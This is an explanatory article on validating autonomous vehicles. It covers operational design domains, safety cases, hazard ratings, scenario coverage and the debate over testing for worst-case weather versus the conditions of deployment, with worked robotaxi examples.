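# Validating autonomous vehicles for the worst conditions or for the conditions they are deployed in

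## Operational design domains and safety cases

An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck that drives itself on public roads for some or all of a trip, such as a driverless robotaxi or freight truck. Developers usually state the roads, speeds, hours and weather in which a vehicle may operate, and try to prove that it is safe there. Critics argue that the proof should begin with the hard conditions, because a vehicle on a public road will sooner or later meet snow, fog or floodwater, whether or not the developer listed them. Much of this disagreement depends on exactly what the technical terms cover.

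Most of that vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task, which consists of steering, braking, watching the road and responding to what happens on it, but not choosing the destination. SAE International recommends against the word "autonomous", which is still in use, arguing that even the most advanced systems follow algorithms and users' commands and so do not govern themselves.

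SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At levels 1 and 2 a human still drives, with help. At level 3 the ADS drives, but a person must stay ready to take over when the system asks. A level 4 system, the kind relevant to robotaxis and driverless trucks, does all the driving within its stated conditions. If something breaks or the conditions change, it must bring the vehicle to a safe stop without human help, so the passenger can be asleep. Level 5 has no stated conditions. Developers assign levels to their own systems based on what they set out to build, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish the level from outside.

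### What the stated conditions contain

SAE International defines a system's operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions in which it is "specifically designed to function", including limits on weather, geography and time of day and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. SAE's examples include a vehicle that works only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph, and a truck that collects parts from a sea port by day and takes them along a fixed route to a distribution center 30 miles away. A system has a single ODD, however many variables define it, and works as designed only while every variable is within range. A robotaxi on a permitted street at a permitted speed is still outside its ODD if the weather exceeds its limits.

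ISO 34503, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for describing ODDs, divides their attributes into three groups (ISO, 2023). Scenery elements are things that stay in place, such as lanes, junctions, road edges, road surfaces, traffic lights and movable bridges. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall, particles in the air, light and the vehicle's data connection. Dynamic elements are the moving objects, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself. Snow can belong to more than one group, since falling snow is an environmental condition while snow on the ground changes the road surface. An ODD that excludes only snowfall therefore does not exclude roads already covered in snow.

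*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to interpret conditions left out of an ODD written in ASAM OpenODD, a format for ODDs that both people and machines can read. In the restrictive mode, any condition the developer did not list is excluded from the ODD. In the permissive mode, it is included. A developer that lists dry roads and rain but forgets snow has therefore excluded snow in the restrictive mode and accepted it in the permissive mode.

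Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, gives good technical reasons for limits, based on what the vehicle can perceive and how reliably it can act. Bright sun at an oblique angle may keep a camera from seeing clearly, and water or ice changes the stopping distance. SAE International adds in a footnote that limits may also reflect revenue prospects and the manufacturer's approach to risk. "No snow" may mean that the car cannot handle snow or that snowy cities did not look profitable, and an outsider cannot tell which from the ODD alone. Testing the car would not fully settle the question either. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, argues in *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020) that a third party cannot determine a vehicle's complete ODD by testing, so it makes the manufacturer responsible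 for describing it.

An ODD describes a system, and ISO has a separate term, the target operational domain, for the place where the system will work. ISO concedes that no practical ODD will cover everything that occurs there. It is not quite consistent on how the two relate, since a single clause describes the target domain as both often wider than the ODD and in general narrower. Where the target domain is wider, as when a robotaxi whose ODD excludes snow operates in a city with snowy winters, ISO asks developers for measures that reduce the risk, including fallback maneuvers for when the vehicle leaves its ODD.

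### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It explains why the evidence supports that claim. Such arguments are common in both standards and engineering practice, according to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), whose worked example concerns safe operation at the limits of an ODD. "Acceptably safe" allows for some residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safety measures. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulty as arguing at design time that this risk will be reasonable when the vehicle operates in its intended ODD.

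Take a robotaxi that serves one city, day and night, in dry weather and rain, with an ODD that excludes snow. Stripped to three lines, its safety case might read:

- Claim: the robotaxi is acceptably safe when it carries passengers without a driver inside its ODD.
- Argument: it drives safely in all the conditions that the ODD allows, it detects when those conditions end, and it then reaches a safe stop.
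- Evidence: simulations, track tests and supervised road miles in dry weather and rain; tests of how reliably it detects snow; tests of how it pulls over on a road that is turning white.

A real safety case would break each line into many smaller claims, each with its own evidence. The argument in the middle line follows Hawkins, who asks developers to demonstrate those same abilities. Hawkins advises developers who cannot show enough safety inside the ODD to restrict it further. The ODD therefore determines how much a developer has to prove, which is a large part of the method's appeal. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) makes the same point about the scope of testing. Hawkins also warns that if the ODD description omits an important condition, the safety work may never consider it, and developers may discover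 it only once the vehicle is on the road.

The robotaxi's safety case still has to cover snow. The developer no longer has to show that the car can drive well in snow for hours, but it does have to show that the car can recognize snow and stop safely in it. ISO also calls for tests of scenarios outside the ODD, to guard against use of the system in situations it wasn't designed for. Regulators have also taken up the safety case. The global rules for driverless vehicles that a UN forum adopted on June 24, 2026 rest on one, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

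### When snow starts in the middle of a trip

A robotaxi's geofence is a map boundary that its software will not let it cross. Because this boundary is fixed, the software can plan every route to stay inside it and refuse any trip that would end outside it. Weather, however, can change during a trip, and snow might begin ten minutes after a passenger gets in on a clear evening.

SAE International accepts that some conditions in an ODD, such as weather, can change quickly, and it does not treat every brief change as a departure from the ODD. An ADS therefore need not respond as soon as snow starts to fall. In SAE's example, a car whose ODD requires visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where they are obscured and continues for a while using its map or the vehicle ahead. The ADS itself determines when a change calls for a response. This is somewhat uncomfortable because snow may degrade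 the same sensors that must measure it.

Then the flakes turn into steady snowfall, and conditions no longer match the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). This is an unplanned ODD exit, unlike the planned exit when a system built only for freeways reaches its off-ramp.

If snow starts falling during a trip, a robotaxi whose operational design domain (ODD) excludes snow must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state, usually stopped, for a vehicle that cannot continue its trip safely. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British Standards Institution's vocabulary, lists leaving the ODD as one reason for such a stop, along with mechanical breakdown and failure of the automated driving system (ADS). In the simplest case, the robotaxi parks at the curb, turns on its hazard lights and calls for assistance, but it has to drive through snow to get there. SAE International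 allows an ADS to operate temporarily outside its ODD during this fallback, perhaps at reduced speed. The robotaxi's design therefore includes a little driving in snow, and the amount depends on how far away the curb is.

A vehicle in a "minimal risk condition" may still pose more than a negligible risk. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the condition ambiguous, and SAE International defines it broadly. The definition covers a stop in the lane of travel, a maneuver out of traffic, and an automatic return to the depot. The condition's stated purpose is only to reduce the risk of a crash. A car that stops in a live lane in a snowstorm therefore meets the definition, though the driver behind it may still be at risk of hitting it.

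### Three meanings of "worst case"

The phrase "worst case" can mean the worst weather that occurs anywhere, the worst foreseeable conditions inside the stated operational design domain, or the worst behavior that a developer assumes of other road users. People can easily switch between these meanings in the middle of an argument.

Even a level 5 vehicle, which has no ODD restrictions, need only manage conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. SAE International gives white-out snow, flooded roads and glare ice as conditions in which a level 5 vehicle might pull over and wait. So requiring proof in the worst weather can hardly mean requiring the vehicle to keep driving through all of it. The sensible requirement is for developers to show what the vehicle will do in such weather, whether that is driving slowly or stopping safely.

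The worst conditions inside the ODD can still be severe. If the robotaxi's ODD allows heavy rain, darkness and 45 mph, it allows all of them at once, on a street with worn lane markings. Hawkins reproduces a list of ODD factors by the researchers Koopman and Fratrik that includes "rare but in-scope elements", such as toll booths and police traffic stops. A developer cannot dismiss these as unlikely, because it claims that the vehicle is safe throughout the ODD.

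Standards writers mostly keep the worst behavior of other road users, such as a child running out between parked cars or a driver running a red light, out of the ODD. An ODD may limit which kinds of road user are present, for instance by keeping a truck to freeways with no pedestrians, but how those road users behave belongs to the test scenarios, for which ISO lets testers choose undesired behavior. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022) gives a good reason for this split. If the ODD included traffic hazards, a system could be highly automated for some hazards and only partially automated for others, and the person in the car could not predict when it would hand back control. A developer can therefore exclude snow from its ODD but not jaywalking. The ministry admits that the separation is not perfectly clean, since visibility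 and traffic density stay in the ODD and both affect which hazards a vehicle meets and how well it detects them.

Deployment-scoped validation means proving a vehicle safe within its stated operational design domain (ODD) and forbidding operation outside it. Worst-case validation means first proving it safe in the hardest conditions it could meet, whether or not its developer intends it to drive in them. Both sides accept some testing for the worst conditions inside the ODD, such as reckless drivers, who are a problem in any season, though they would disagree about how far to take it. The dispute is mainly about whether validation must also cover the worst weather anywhere.

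A developer could be required to validate its vehicles either for the worst conditions or only for the conditions they are deployed in before they drive on public roads with nobody at the wheel. The developer of the robotaxi above would have to validate the car in snow under the first requirement, but under the second it would need only evidence from dry and rainy streets and a tested way of stopping when it snows.

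## The case for validating the conditions of deployment

Waymo and Aurora, whose driverless trucks haul freight in Texas, both aim to prove their vehicles safe for one deployment at a time. Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101* (2022) describes a separate safety case for each use, vehicle type and operational design domain, so a freight route from Dallas to Houston would not share a safety case with a city robotaxi service. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo, explains that the company approves a particular configuration of hardware and software for a particular deployment.

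### Why developers limit the claim

Sensible people stay home in an ice storm, and by 2019 much of the industry had accepted that self-driving vehicles have limits too. Speakers at a safety summit that year acknowledged that no self-driving vehicle could drive safely "under all conditions", according to Mobility Engineering's *Silicon Valley Summit Refines Autonomous Safety Thinking*. This is a good reason to exclude some conditions from an ODD, but it does not by itself justify testing only the conditions that remain.

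A safety claim with no limits on conditions is also impossible to test. Waymo (2020) points out that nobody can test every conceivable scenario, so developers should choose the ones that pose likely risks in a given ODD. Even a requirement as basic as detection range depends on the ODD. A car for highways needs to detect objects farther ahead than a car for 25 mph residential streets, so engineers cannot set the required range until they know which roads the car will use.

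Supporters of deployment-scoped validation also want to judge a vehicle on the risk it actually imposes. Snow adds very little risk in Phoenix, however badly the car would handle it. Favarò and colleagues apply the same reasoning to rain. A downpour of a given strength may be within the ODD everywhere but more frequent in some cities than in others, so Waymo can adjust how many miles it allows in each. For its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), Aurora reconstructed fatal collisions from 2018 to 2022 that involved human-driven heavy trucks on its route between Dallas and Houston. In 29 of them, Aurora's system could have been driving the truck that started the collision, and in simulation it prevented all 29. This is relevant evidence for that route, but it covers only crashes that humans caused, so it cannot reveal kinds of crash that only a machine would cause.

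The last argument is that a developer that starts with a narrow set of conditions can put a useful vehicle on the road while it works on harder ones. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, on the lives that could be lost by waiting for near-perfect vehicles. Guidance from the University of York recommends starting with a restricted set of scenarios that developers can handle with high confidence, then expanding as validation continues. Aurora roughly follows this approach and planned to add harsh weather even before its commercial launch, as Lamba (2025) reported for Reuters.

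### One hazard from start to finish

The example is again the robotaxi whose ODD allows rain but excludes snow, and it is assumed to serve roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph. The hazard considered is heavy rain on a 40 mph road. The figures below for rain, failures and mileage are illustrative.

The standard UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories developed with the company Edge Case Research, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain but prescribes no particular design process, as Waymo notes. Developers use ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to analyze hazards.

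The developer begins by writing the ODD. Aurora starts with the area where it wants to operate, defines the ODD from the roads and conditions there, simulates the scenarios it expects, and has trained drivers collect data by driving the roads manually. Some of its launch limits were numerical, such as sustained winds of up to 25 mph and gusts of up to 35 mph, but its published limit for rain was "light to medium", which two engineers could interpret differently. The robotaxi's developer needs a numerical rain limit, such as 20 millimeters an hour.

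The rain is the triggering condition, and the hazard is that the car travels too fast to stop for whatever is ahead. If a nozzle that cleans a sensor breaks during the storm, the problem falls under ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. If every part works as designed but the sensors cannot detect objects far enough ahead in the rain, it falls under ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality". Much of the trouble with weather falls under ISO 21448 because it can occur without a malfunction.

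ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether the system handles them safely and whether the developers know about them. Aurora gives examples. Steering around a disabled vehicle on the shoulder is known and safe. Ice is known and unsafe, so Aurora keeps its trucks off icy roads. A helicopter landing on the highway is an unknown scenario that the system would probably handle safely. The dangerous scenarios are both unsafe and unknown, as a truck carrying windmill blades would be to a developer who had never considered oversized loads. Engineers look for these through brainstorming, simulation and driving, so that they at least become known. Heavy rain on a 40 mph road is a known scenario, presumed unsafe until the test results are in.

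The developer then rates the hazard. ISO 26262 uses three scales:

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4. As a guide, a situation that takes up less than 1% of operating time is E2, one that takes up 1 to 10% is E3, and anything more common is E4.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that fewer than 90% of drivers or other people involved could avoid the harm.

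Together the ratings give an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous engineering. Combinations that pose less risk than those at level A need no level.

A crash at 40 mph can kill, so the hazard is S3. C3 is the prudent rating because nobody sits at the wheel to correct the car's mistake. If heavy rain falls during 1.5% of operating hours, exposure is E3 and the level is C. But the hazard arises only on the faster roads, where the car spends 20% of its hours. If rain and road type are independent, exposure drops to 0.3% of hours, which lowers the exposure rating to E2 and the level to B. The level drops only because the situation is described in more detail. ISO 26262 requires engineers to make sure that the level of detail does not lower the rating inappropriately.

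ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so a developer who applies its scales to rain is using them outside the standard's scope, mainly to decide which hazards deserve the most work. Waymo does not rely strictly on the standard, which it considers an imperfect fit for a level 4 vehicle because of the many conditions in the ODD and the interactions between parts of the system.

Acceptance criteria define how much risk is too much. It follows from the definitions in *Risk Management Core* (2023) that "safe" has no definite meaning without such criteria. Favarò and colleagues list twelve, several of which concern collisions. Waymo compares the predicted number of collisions per million miles, separated by severity, with an adjusted human benchmark. In simulated conflicts that other road users start, it also compares the vehicle with a reference model, such as one of an unimpaired driver who is watching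 the conflict. The paper describes what Waymo measures but omits the passing scores.

The choice of benchmark matters a lot in rain. People crash more often in heavy rain, so matching human drivers in a downpour is an easier test for a car than matching their average across all weather. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that the European Union's 2022 regulation ties acceptance criteria to the system's operational design domain (ODD) but does not settle such questions. The robotaxi's developer could instead avoid comparison with human drivers and allow at most one failure in 1,000 dangerous encounters, such as a stalled car or deep water in the lane.

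The next step is to choose scenarios, which have to include situations the fleet has rarely or never encountered. Aurora replays common events from the road in simulation, creates many variations of rare ones, and uses a list of crash types compiled by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to build scenarios it has never encountered. It has also collected data on test tracks with pedestrians lying in the road. The robotaxi's developer would replay the car's rainy drives with heavier rain, higher speeds and worn lane markings, then add the stalled car at night.

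The developer can then estimate residual risk. If a fleet drives 10 million miles a year, 0.3% of them in heavy rain on the faster roads, it covers 30,000 such miles. At one dangerous encounter every 500 miles, it has 60 encounters a year, and cars that meet the target would fail in about one encounter every 17 years. But if the developer has run only 30 heavy-rain tests, passing all of them rules out (at 95% confidence) only failure rates above roughly one in ten, and a rate of one in ten would mean six failures a year. Real estimates are messier, and Favarò and colleagues concede that nobody can currently combine all the sources of risk into a single number. Waymo's managers weigh the criteria together and use judgment.

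The last step is to restrict the ODD where the evidence is thin. The developer could run about 3,000 heavy-rain tests, which would support the one-in-1,000 target if the car passed them all. Until then, it could exclude heavy rain, keep the car on slower streets during it, or cap the fleet's mileage. Favarò and colleagues treat control of the ODD and of mileage as ordinary tools for managing residual risk, and give denser fog as an example of a condition to add gradually. On April 20, 2026, Waymo excluded more conditions from its ODD through weather controls and map changes, after one of its empty cars drove at reduced speed into an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

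### Measuring coverage

All of this depends on whether the scenarios cover the ODD, and developers can easily leave things out of the ODD description. In the 2019 workshop paper *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik note that federal guidance named road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". Their paper is largely an attempt to list those other constraints, which include the slope and camber of the road, electromagnetic interference, temporary traffic rules during a hurricane evacuation, and how recently the map was updated. It also lists objects, events, maneuvers and faults, such as water-filled potholes, washed-out bridges, falling leaves, and sensors dirtied by salt spray or smashed insects. They call their list almost certainly incomplete.

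The list is hard to cover both because it is long and because conditions combine. Koopman and Fratrik want the developer to take every combination of ODD, events, maneuvers and faults and either show that the vehicle can handle it or place it out of bounds. They warn against dismissing combinations as unlikely, since unlikely events happen regularly in a large fleet.

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of listed categories that at least one test has touched. *WM-Cov* (2026) computes this separately for each dimension, then does the same for selected pairs of dimensions and combines the results in a weighted sum. The pairs matter. Suppose the robotaxi's developer distinguishes four levels of rain, three speed ranges, and day from night, and runs four tests:

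| Rain | Speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| None | Up to 25 mph | Day |
| Light | 30–35 mph | Night |
| Moderate | 40–45 mph | Day |
| Heavy | Up to 25 mph | Night |

Every category appears at least once, so single-category coverage is 100%. But the categories form 26 pairs across dimensions, and the four tests cover only 12 of them, or 46%. One of the missing pairs is heavy rain at 40 to 45 mph, the hazard the developer was worried about.

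Coverage also depends on whether the developer compares its scenarios with the ODD or with its driving data, a distinction made in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024). Scenarios that faithfully represent the recorded drives could still miss heavy rain if the developer did most of its recording in a dry year. There is no agreed threshold for sufficient coverage. The paper leaves this to future work, and *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) cites a persistent gap between the number of scenarios that the statistics require and the number that computers can feasibly run.

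Counting categories treats a condition that occurs every day like one that occurs once a year. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) therefore describes an ODD as a probability distribution over classes of situations. For example, an image classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs scores 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86% if the numbers are swapped. Neither score predicts its accuracy in Germany, where by Wiesbrock's figures there are about four cats to every three dogs and the classifier would score 90.7%.

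Engineers would struggle to write down a probability for every combination of conditions. Wiesbrock asks them for the frequency of each condition and a description of how the conditions depend on one another, and algorithms then calculate the probabilities of the combinations. For the robotaxi, that description would replace the assumption that rain and road type are independent. If the faster roads run through the wetter side of town, the true exposure is above 0.3%. However, Wiesbrock's detailed example is an automatic train, and city streets would be much harder to model.

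A developer can also use a distribution to calculate how many tests are enough. One of Wiesbrock's formulas is n ≥ (z/d)² × p, where n is the number of tests, p is the expected failure rate, d is the tolerated error in the estimate, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For an expected failure rate of 0.0005 and an error of 0.0004, the developer needs about 12,000 tests drawn at random from the ODD. If the measured failure rate is below 0.0006, the system meets a limit of one failure in 1,000.

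This is less reassuring for rare conditions. Only about 36 of the 12,000 tests would involve heavy rain on the faster roads. If the car failed one in ten of those, the failures would add only 0.0003 to the overall failure rate, and the car could still pass. Wiesbrock illustrates the same problem with a system for detecting people on the tracks, which meets its average target while missing people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin. The remedy is to apply the target to each group separately, which for the robotaxi means running thousands of tests in heavy rain alone. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes a way to do this without distorting the average, which is to test a rare condition more often than it occurs and then weight each result by the condition's real frequency divided by its frequency in the tests. If heavy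 rain makes up 30% of the tests and 0.3% of the driving, each heavy-rain result gets a weight of one hundredth.

Deployment-scoped validation can therefore handle rare conditions that the developer has listed, provided that it sets a target for each. This does not work for a condition that nobody listed, because there is no empty category to show that tests are missing and no probability to use as a weight.

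### Making the claim true by narrowing it

The last step in the procedure is the weakest, because a developer can pass any test if it is always allowed to restrict the ODD. A car that drives only at 5 mph around an empty parking lot on dry afternoons is almost certainly safe within its ODD, but its safety case, though sound, would be nearly worthless. The robotaxi's developer does something similar on a smaller scale when it excludes driving on the faster roads in heavy rain, which makes the safety claim easier to prove without making the car drive any better.

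In its hazard analysis, Aurora lists restrictions on use as countermeasures, alongside changes to the system itself, and reclassifies an unsafe scenario as safe once a countermeasure has been shown to work. A count of scenarios reclassified as safe could therefore include some that the truck can now handle and others that it now avoids.

Supporters can fairly answer that avoiding dangerous conditions works. For a family driving on an icy highway, a truck that stayed in its depot is at least as safe as one that can handle ice. Developers also have a commercial reason to widen their ODDs, since a robotaxi earns nothing while it is parked. After an April 2026 flood, Waymo's customers in San Antonio waited about five months for service to resume, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

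But excluding heavy rain from the ODD works only if the vehicle actually avoids it, so the safety case still has to cover heavy rain, just as it had to cover snow. Some descriptions of the method leave this out. *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) calls test cases outside the ODD unnecessary, since nobody expects the system to respond there. The objection succeeds against that version, because the developer could remove heavy rain from the ODD and never again consider how the car behaves in it. Koopman and Fratrik's stricter version requires the developer to ensure that the vehicle either operates safely or can recognize and mitigate an excursion beyond its ODD.

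Aurora's stated practice is closer to the stricter version. Its software prohibits autonomous driving outside the ODD and restricts routes by road type and speed, while other triggers detect conditions that no written restriction covers. The truck may then slow down, pull over or alert a remote specialist. The worked example in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* requires evidence that the vehicle monitors its ODD correctly and that detecting an exit starts the maneuver to a safe stop. The developer must also count how often a triggered maneuver ended in a minimal risk condition.

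Because of these extra claims, narrowing a weather limit saves much less validation work than it first appears to. Suppose the robotaxi's developer cut the rain limit from 20 millimeters an hour to zero. It would no longer need evidence that the car can drive safely through a whole rainy evening. But the car would reach the edge of its ODD at the start of every shower, perhaps a hundred times a year instead of five, and each time it would have to notice the rain and find somewhere to stop. Keeping the limit at 20 millimeters means fewer exits but harder ones, because the car has to look for a place to stop in very heavy rain, perhaps on a 40 mph road with no shoulder.

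## The case for validating the worst conditions

A robotaxi's hardest moments come when rain exceeds the limit its developer has set. Supporters of worst-case validation want the developer to start by proving the car safe in those conditions, before it carries anyone in dry weather. Not everyone whose arguments support this position accepts it. Many of the arguments come from Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years. Koopman does not reject limits on a car's operational design domain (ODD), including weather limits. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he argues that what Waymo should do about cars that pass stopped school buses depends on the ODD.

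### Rare events and serious harm

Severe crashes are so rare per mile that a developer will hardly see them in its data. Koopman writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that "risk matters more than frequency in life-critical systems," and compares severe crashes to lottery prizes. A sample of a million Powerball tickets would probably contain no prize of $1 million or more, even though those prizes are why people play.

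A developer could still manage rare events if there were only a few kinds. Koopman (2018) works through two cases in slides for a NASA workshop. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles and drives a billion test miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, the developer would see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles, the test miles would contain about 1,000 surprises, nearly all of different kinds, so the developer would see only 1% of the kinds. Fixing all of those would increase the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

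Nobody knows which of the two cases real roads resemble. Koopman's slides have a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", the statistical name for the second case. If real roads resemble that case, a developer cannot make its vehicles safe just by fixing the problems its fleet encounters.

That supports worst-case validation less than it seems to, because nobody can include 100,000 unknown surprises in a list of worst conditions either. Snow and floods are easier to test because everyone knows about them, and a developer can recreate them on a track or in simulation. They are surprises only if they are missing from the car's training data. Koopman similarly defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is in the world, so a heavy parka is an edge case for a car trained only in summer.

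### A fleet with one driver

Human drivers make different mistakes in a storm, but copies of one ADS are likely to make the same mistake. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman told the journalist Yoshida that computer drivers "all react the same way", resulting in "a common cause failure" across every deployed vehicle. Even if 98% of a fleet of 1,000 cars handle a situation correctly, 20 cars are in trouble at the same time.

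The usual example is the San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025, when hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis stalled. But Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars themselves did not seem to have failed, and blamed an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not assist so many cars at once and should have suspended service earlier. Waymo said that it had set up its cars' confirmation process during early deployment and was adapting it to a larger fleet, which had grown to more than 2,500 vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

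This diagnosis makes the blackout more relevant to weather limits. Snow can reach a whole city, so every robotaxi whose ODD excludes snow could leave its ODD at about the same time. A developer that tests how one car pulls over would miss how the cars compete for curb space and remote staff. If 1,000 cars each needed three minutes of help and 50 people were on duty, the last car would wait about an hour, perhaps in a traffic lane.

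Koopman wants to test this with a full-scale rehearsal in San Francisco. The US Federal Aviation Administration already requires airports to hold a full-scale emergency exercise every three years. Koopman and the engineer Missy Cummings also told Insurance Journal that operators should have to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets grow.

Shared software has the advantage that one correction reaches every car. After the blackout, Waymo began updating its whole fleet to recognize power outages and "navigate more decisively". No city can retrain all its human drivers in a month. But the update came after the cars had blocked the streets, and proponents of worst-case validation want developers to find such failures first.

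### Winter cities

In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), which describes its work on snow, Waymo calls winter the time "when riders need reliable transportation most".

This is a good reason to build a car that can drive in snow, but it is less clearly a reason to demand proof of that before the car may drive in sunshine. Steven Waslander, who leads research on winter driving at the University of Toronto, told Andrew Miller for Changing Lanes' *Automated Driving in Winter Conditions* that the chance of a crash is roughly 50% to 100% higher than normal on bad-weather days. A robotaxi that waits out the storm avoids that extra risk, but whether the city avoids it depends on what the passenger does instead. If the passenger drives home in an old car or walks along an unplowed road, parking the robotaxi has improved the company's crash record but may not have made anyone safer.

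Officials in snowy cities object more directly that they can learn little from a good record in mild weather. At a hearing in July 2025, Boston city councilor Ed Flynn listed double-parked cars, delivery vehicles and constant roadwork, then added, "And in winter, we have snow banks," as CBS News' *Protest held against Waymo in Boston* reported. In Minneapolis, supporters of local oversight have made a similar point about icy intersections and snow-covered roads, according to MinneapoliMedia's *Minneapolis Moves to Regulate Driverless Vehicles Before Waymo Arrives*. Waymo's figures show far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, but they cover only the places where it operates.

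Koopman wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to an engineers' mailing list, that any change in the operating environment may invalidate previous experience. Waslander told Changing Lanes that winter also changes how people behave. Cars slide through stop signs, snow plows hold up traffic, and people stand in the road pushing cars out of snowbanks. A car that learned to drive in Phoenix could misjudge all this even with perfect sensors. Miller argues that until these systems can handle winter, "most of the world will never have self-driving activity", at least at scale.

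A supporter of deployment-scoped validation can agree with nearly all of this. A safety case for Phoenix is not meant to cover Minneapolis. Waymo is starting in Toronto with drivers behind the wheel and does not plan to carry passengers there until 2028, according to CP24's *Waymo to launch robotaxis in Toronto* (2026). But the complaint holds against anyone who cites crash rates from warm cities to argue that a cold city should allow the cars.

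The two camps also differ over when the work should begin. Waslander and colleagues released data they had recorded over 33 kilometers of winter driving in Ontario in 2018 and 2019, so that other developers could train on it. "We want the world to be working on driving everywhere," Waslander said at the time, according to the University of Waterloo's *Teaching self-driving cars how to handle the worst of winter*.

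### Methods that start from the worst case

A developer that accepts these arguments still needs a way to validate its vehicles for conditions they have rarely or never driven in. Engineers have several methods that start with the worst case and work backwards.

Researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety because they thought test miles could never show that a self-driving car is safe enough. Human drivers have a fatal crash about once in a million hours. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) suggest that society would want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing that would take about 30 billion test miles, and the developer would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

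So they wrote driving rules whose consequences engineers can prove. The simplest rule is to keep far enough behind the car ahead that a sudden stop cannot cause a crash. The minimum distance is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

where v₁ is the speed of the rear car, v₂ is the speed of the car ahead, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is the least it will then brake, and B is the hardest the car ahead might brake. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The terms with v₁ and a add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the term with v₂ subtracts the distance the car ahead covers before it stops.

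In an illustrative example, two cars travel one behind the other at 18 meters per second, about 40 mph, on a dry road. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s² or more, while the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The safe following distance is 9 + 0.25 + 30.1 − 20.25, or about 19 meters.

The proof is by induction. A crash can happen only after the gap has become too short, and whenever the gap becomes too short, the rear car must brake by at least b once the response time is over. If the rear car always does this, it never hits the car ahead, provided that the car ahead never brakes harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for movement along the lane using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

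The guarantee covers the worst *behavior* that the developer assumes, and the weather enters only through the braking figures. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that these values can differ for wet roads, ice and snow, and want regulators to set them. Suppose that on packed snow the rear car can count on braking at only 2 m/s² and the car ahead can brake at no more than 3 m/s². The safe following distance then rises to about 45 meters. The proof would still be correct, but a robotaxi that misclassifies the snow as dry pavement would keep only 19 meters and treat that distance as safe.

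Even a car that notices the snow immediately is already too close to the car ahead. *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, a paper from the German research organization Fraunhofer, examines whether the car can still brake hard enough if the one ahead makes an emergency stop, and how long it will take to be safe again. The answers determine whether it may keep driving or must stop. In the example above, the robotaxi could slow to 16 meters per second and would have a safe gap after about four seconds. Until then, hard braking by the car ahead could cause a crash.

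The Mobileye researchers rely on redundancy for visibility, so that at least two independent subsystems detect every object. Heavy snow could weaken both at the same time, in which case their failures would not be independent.

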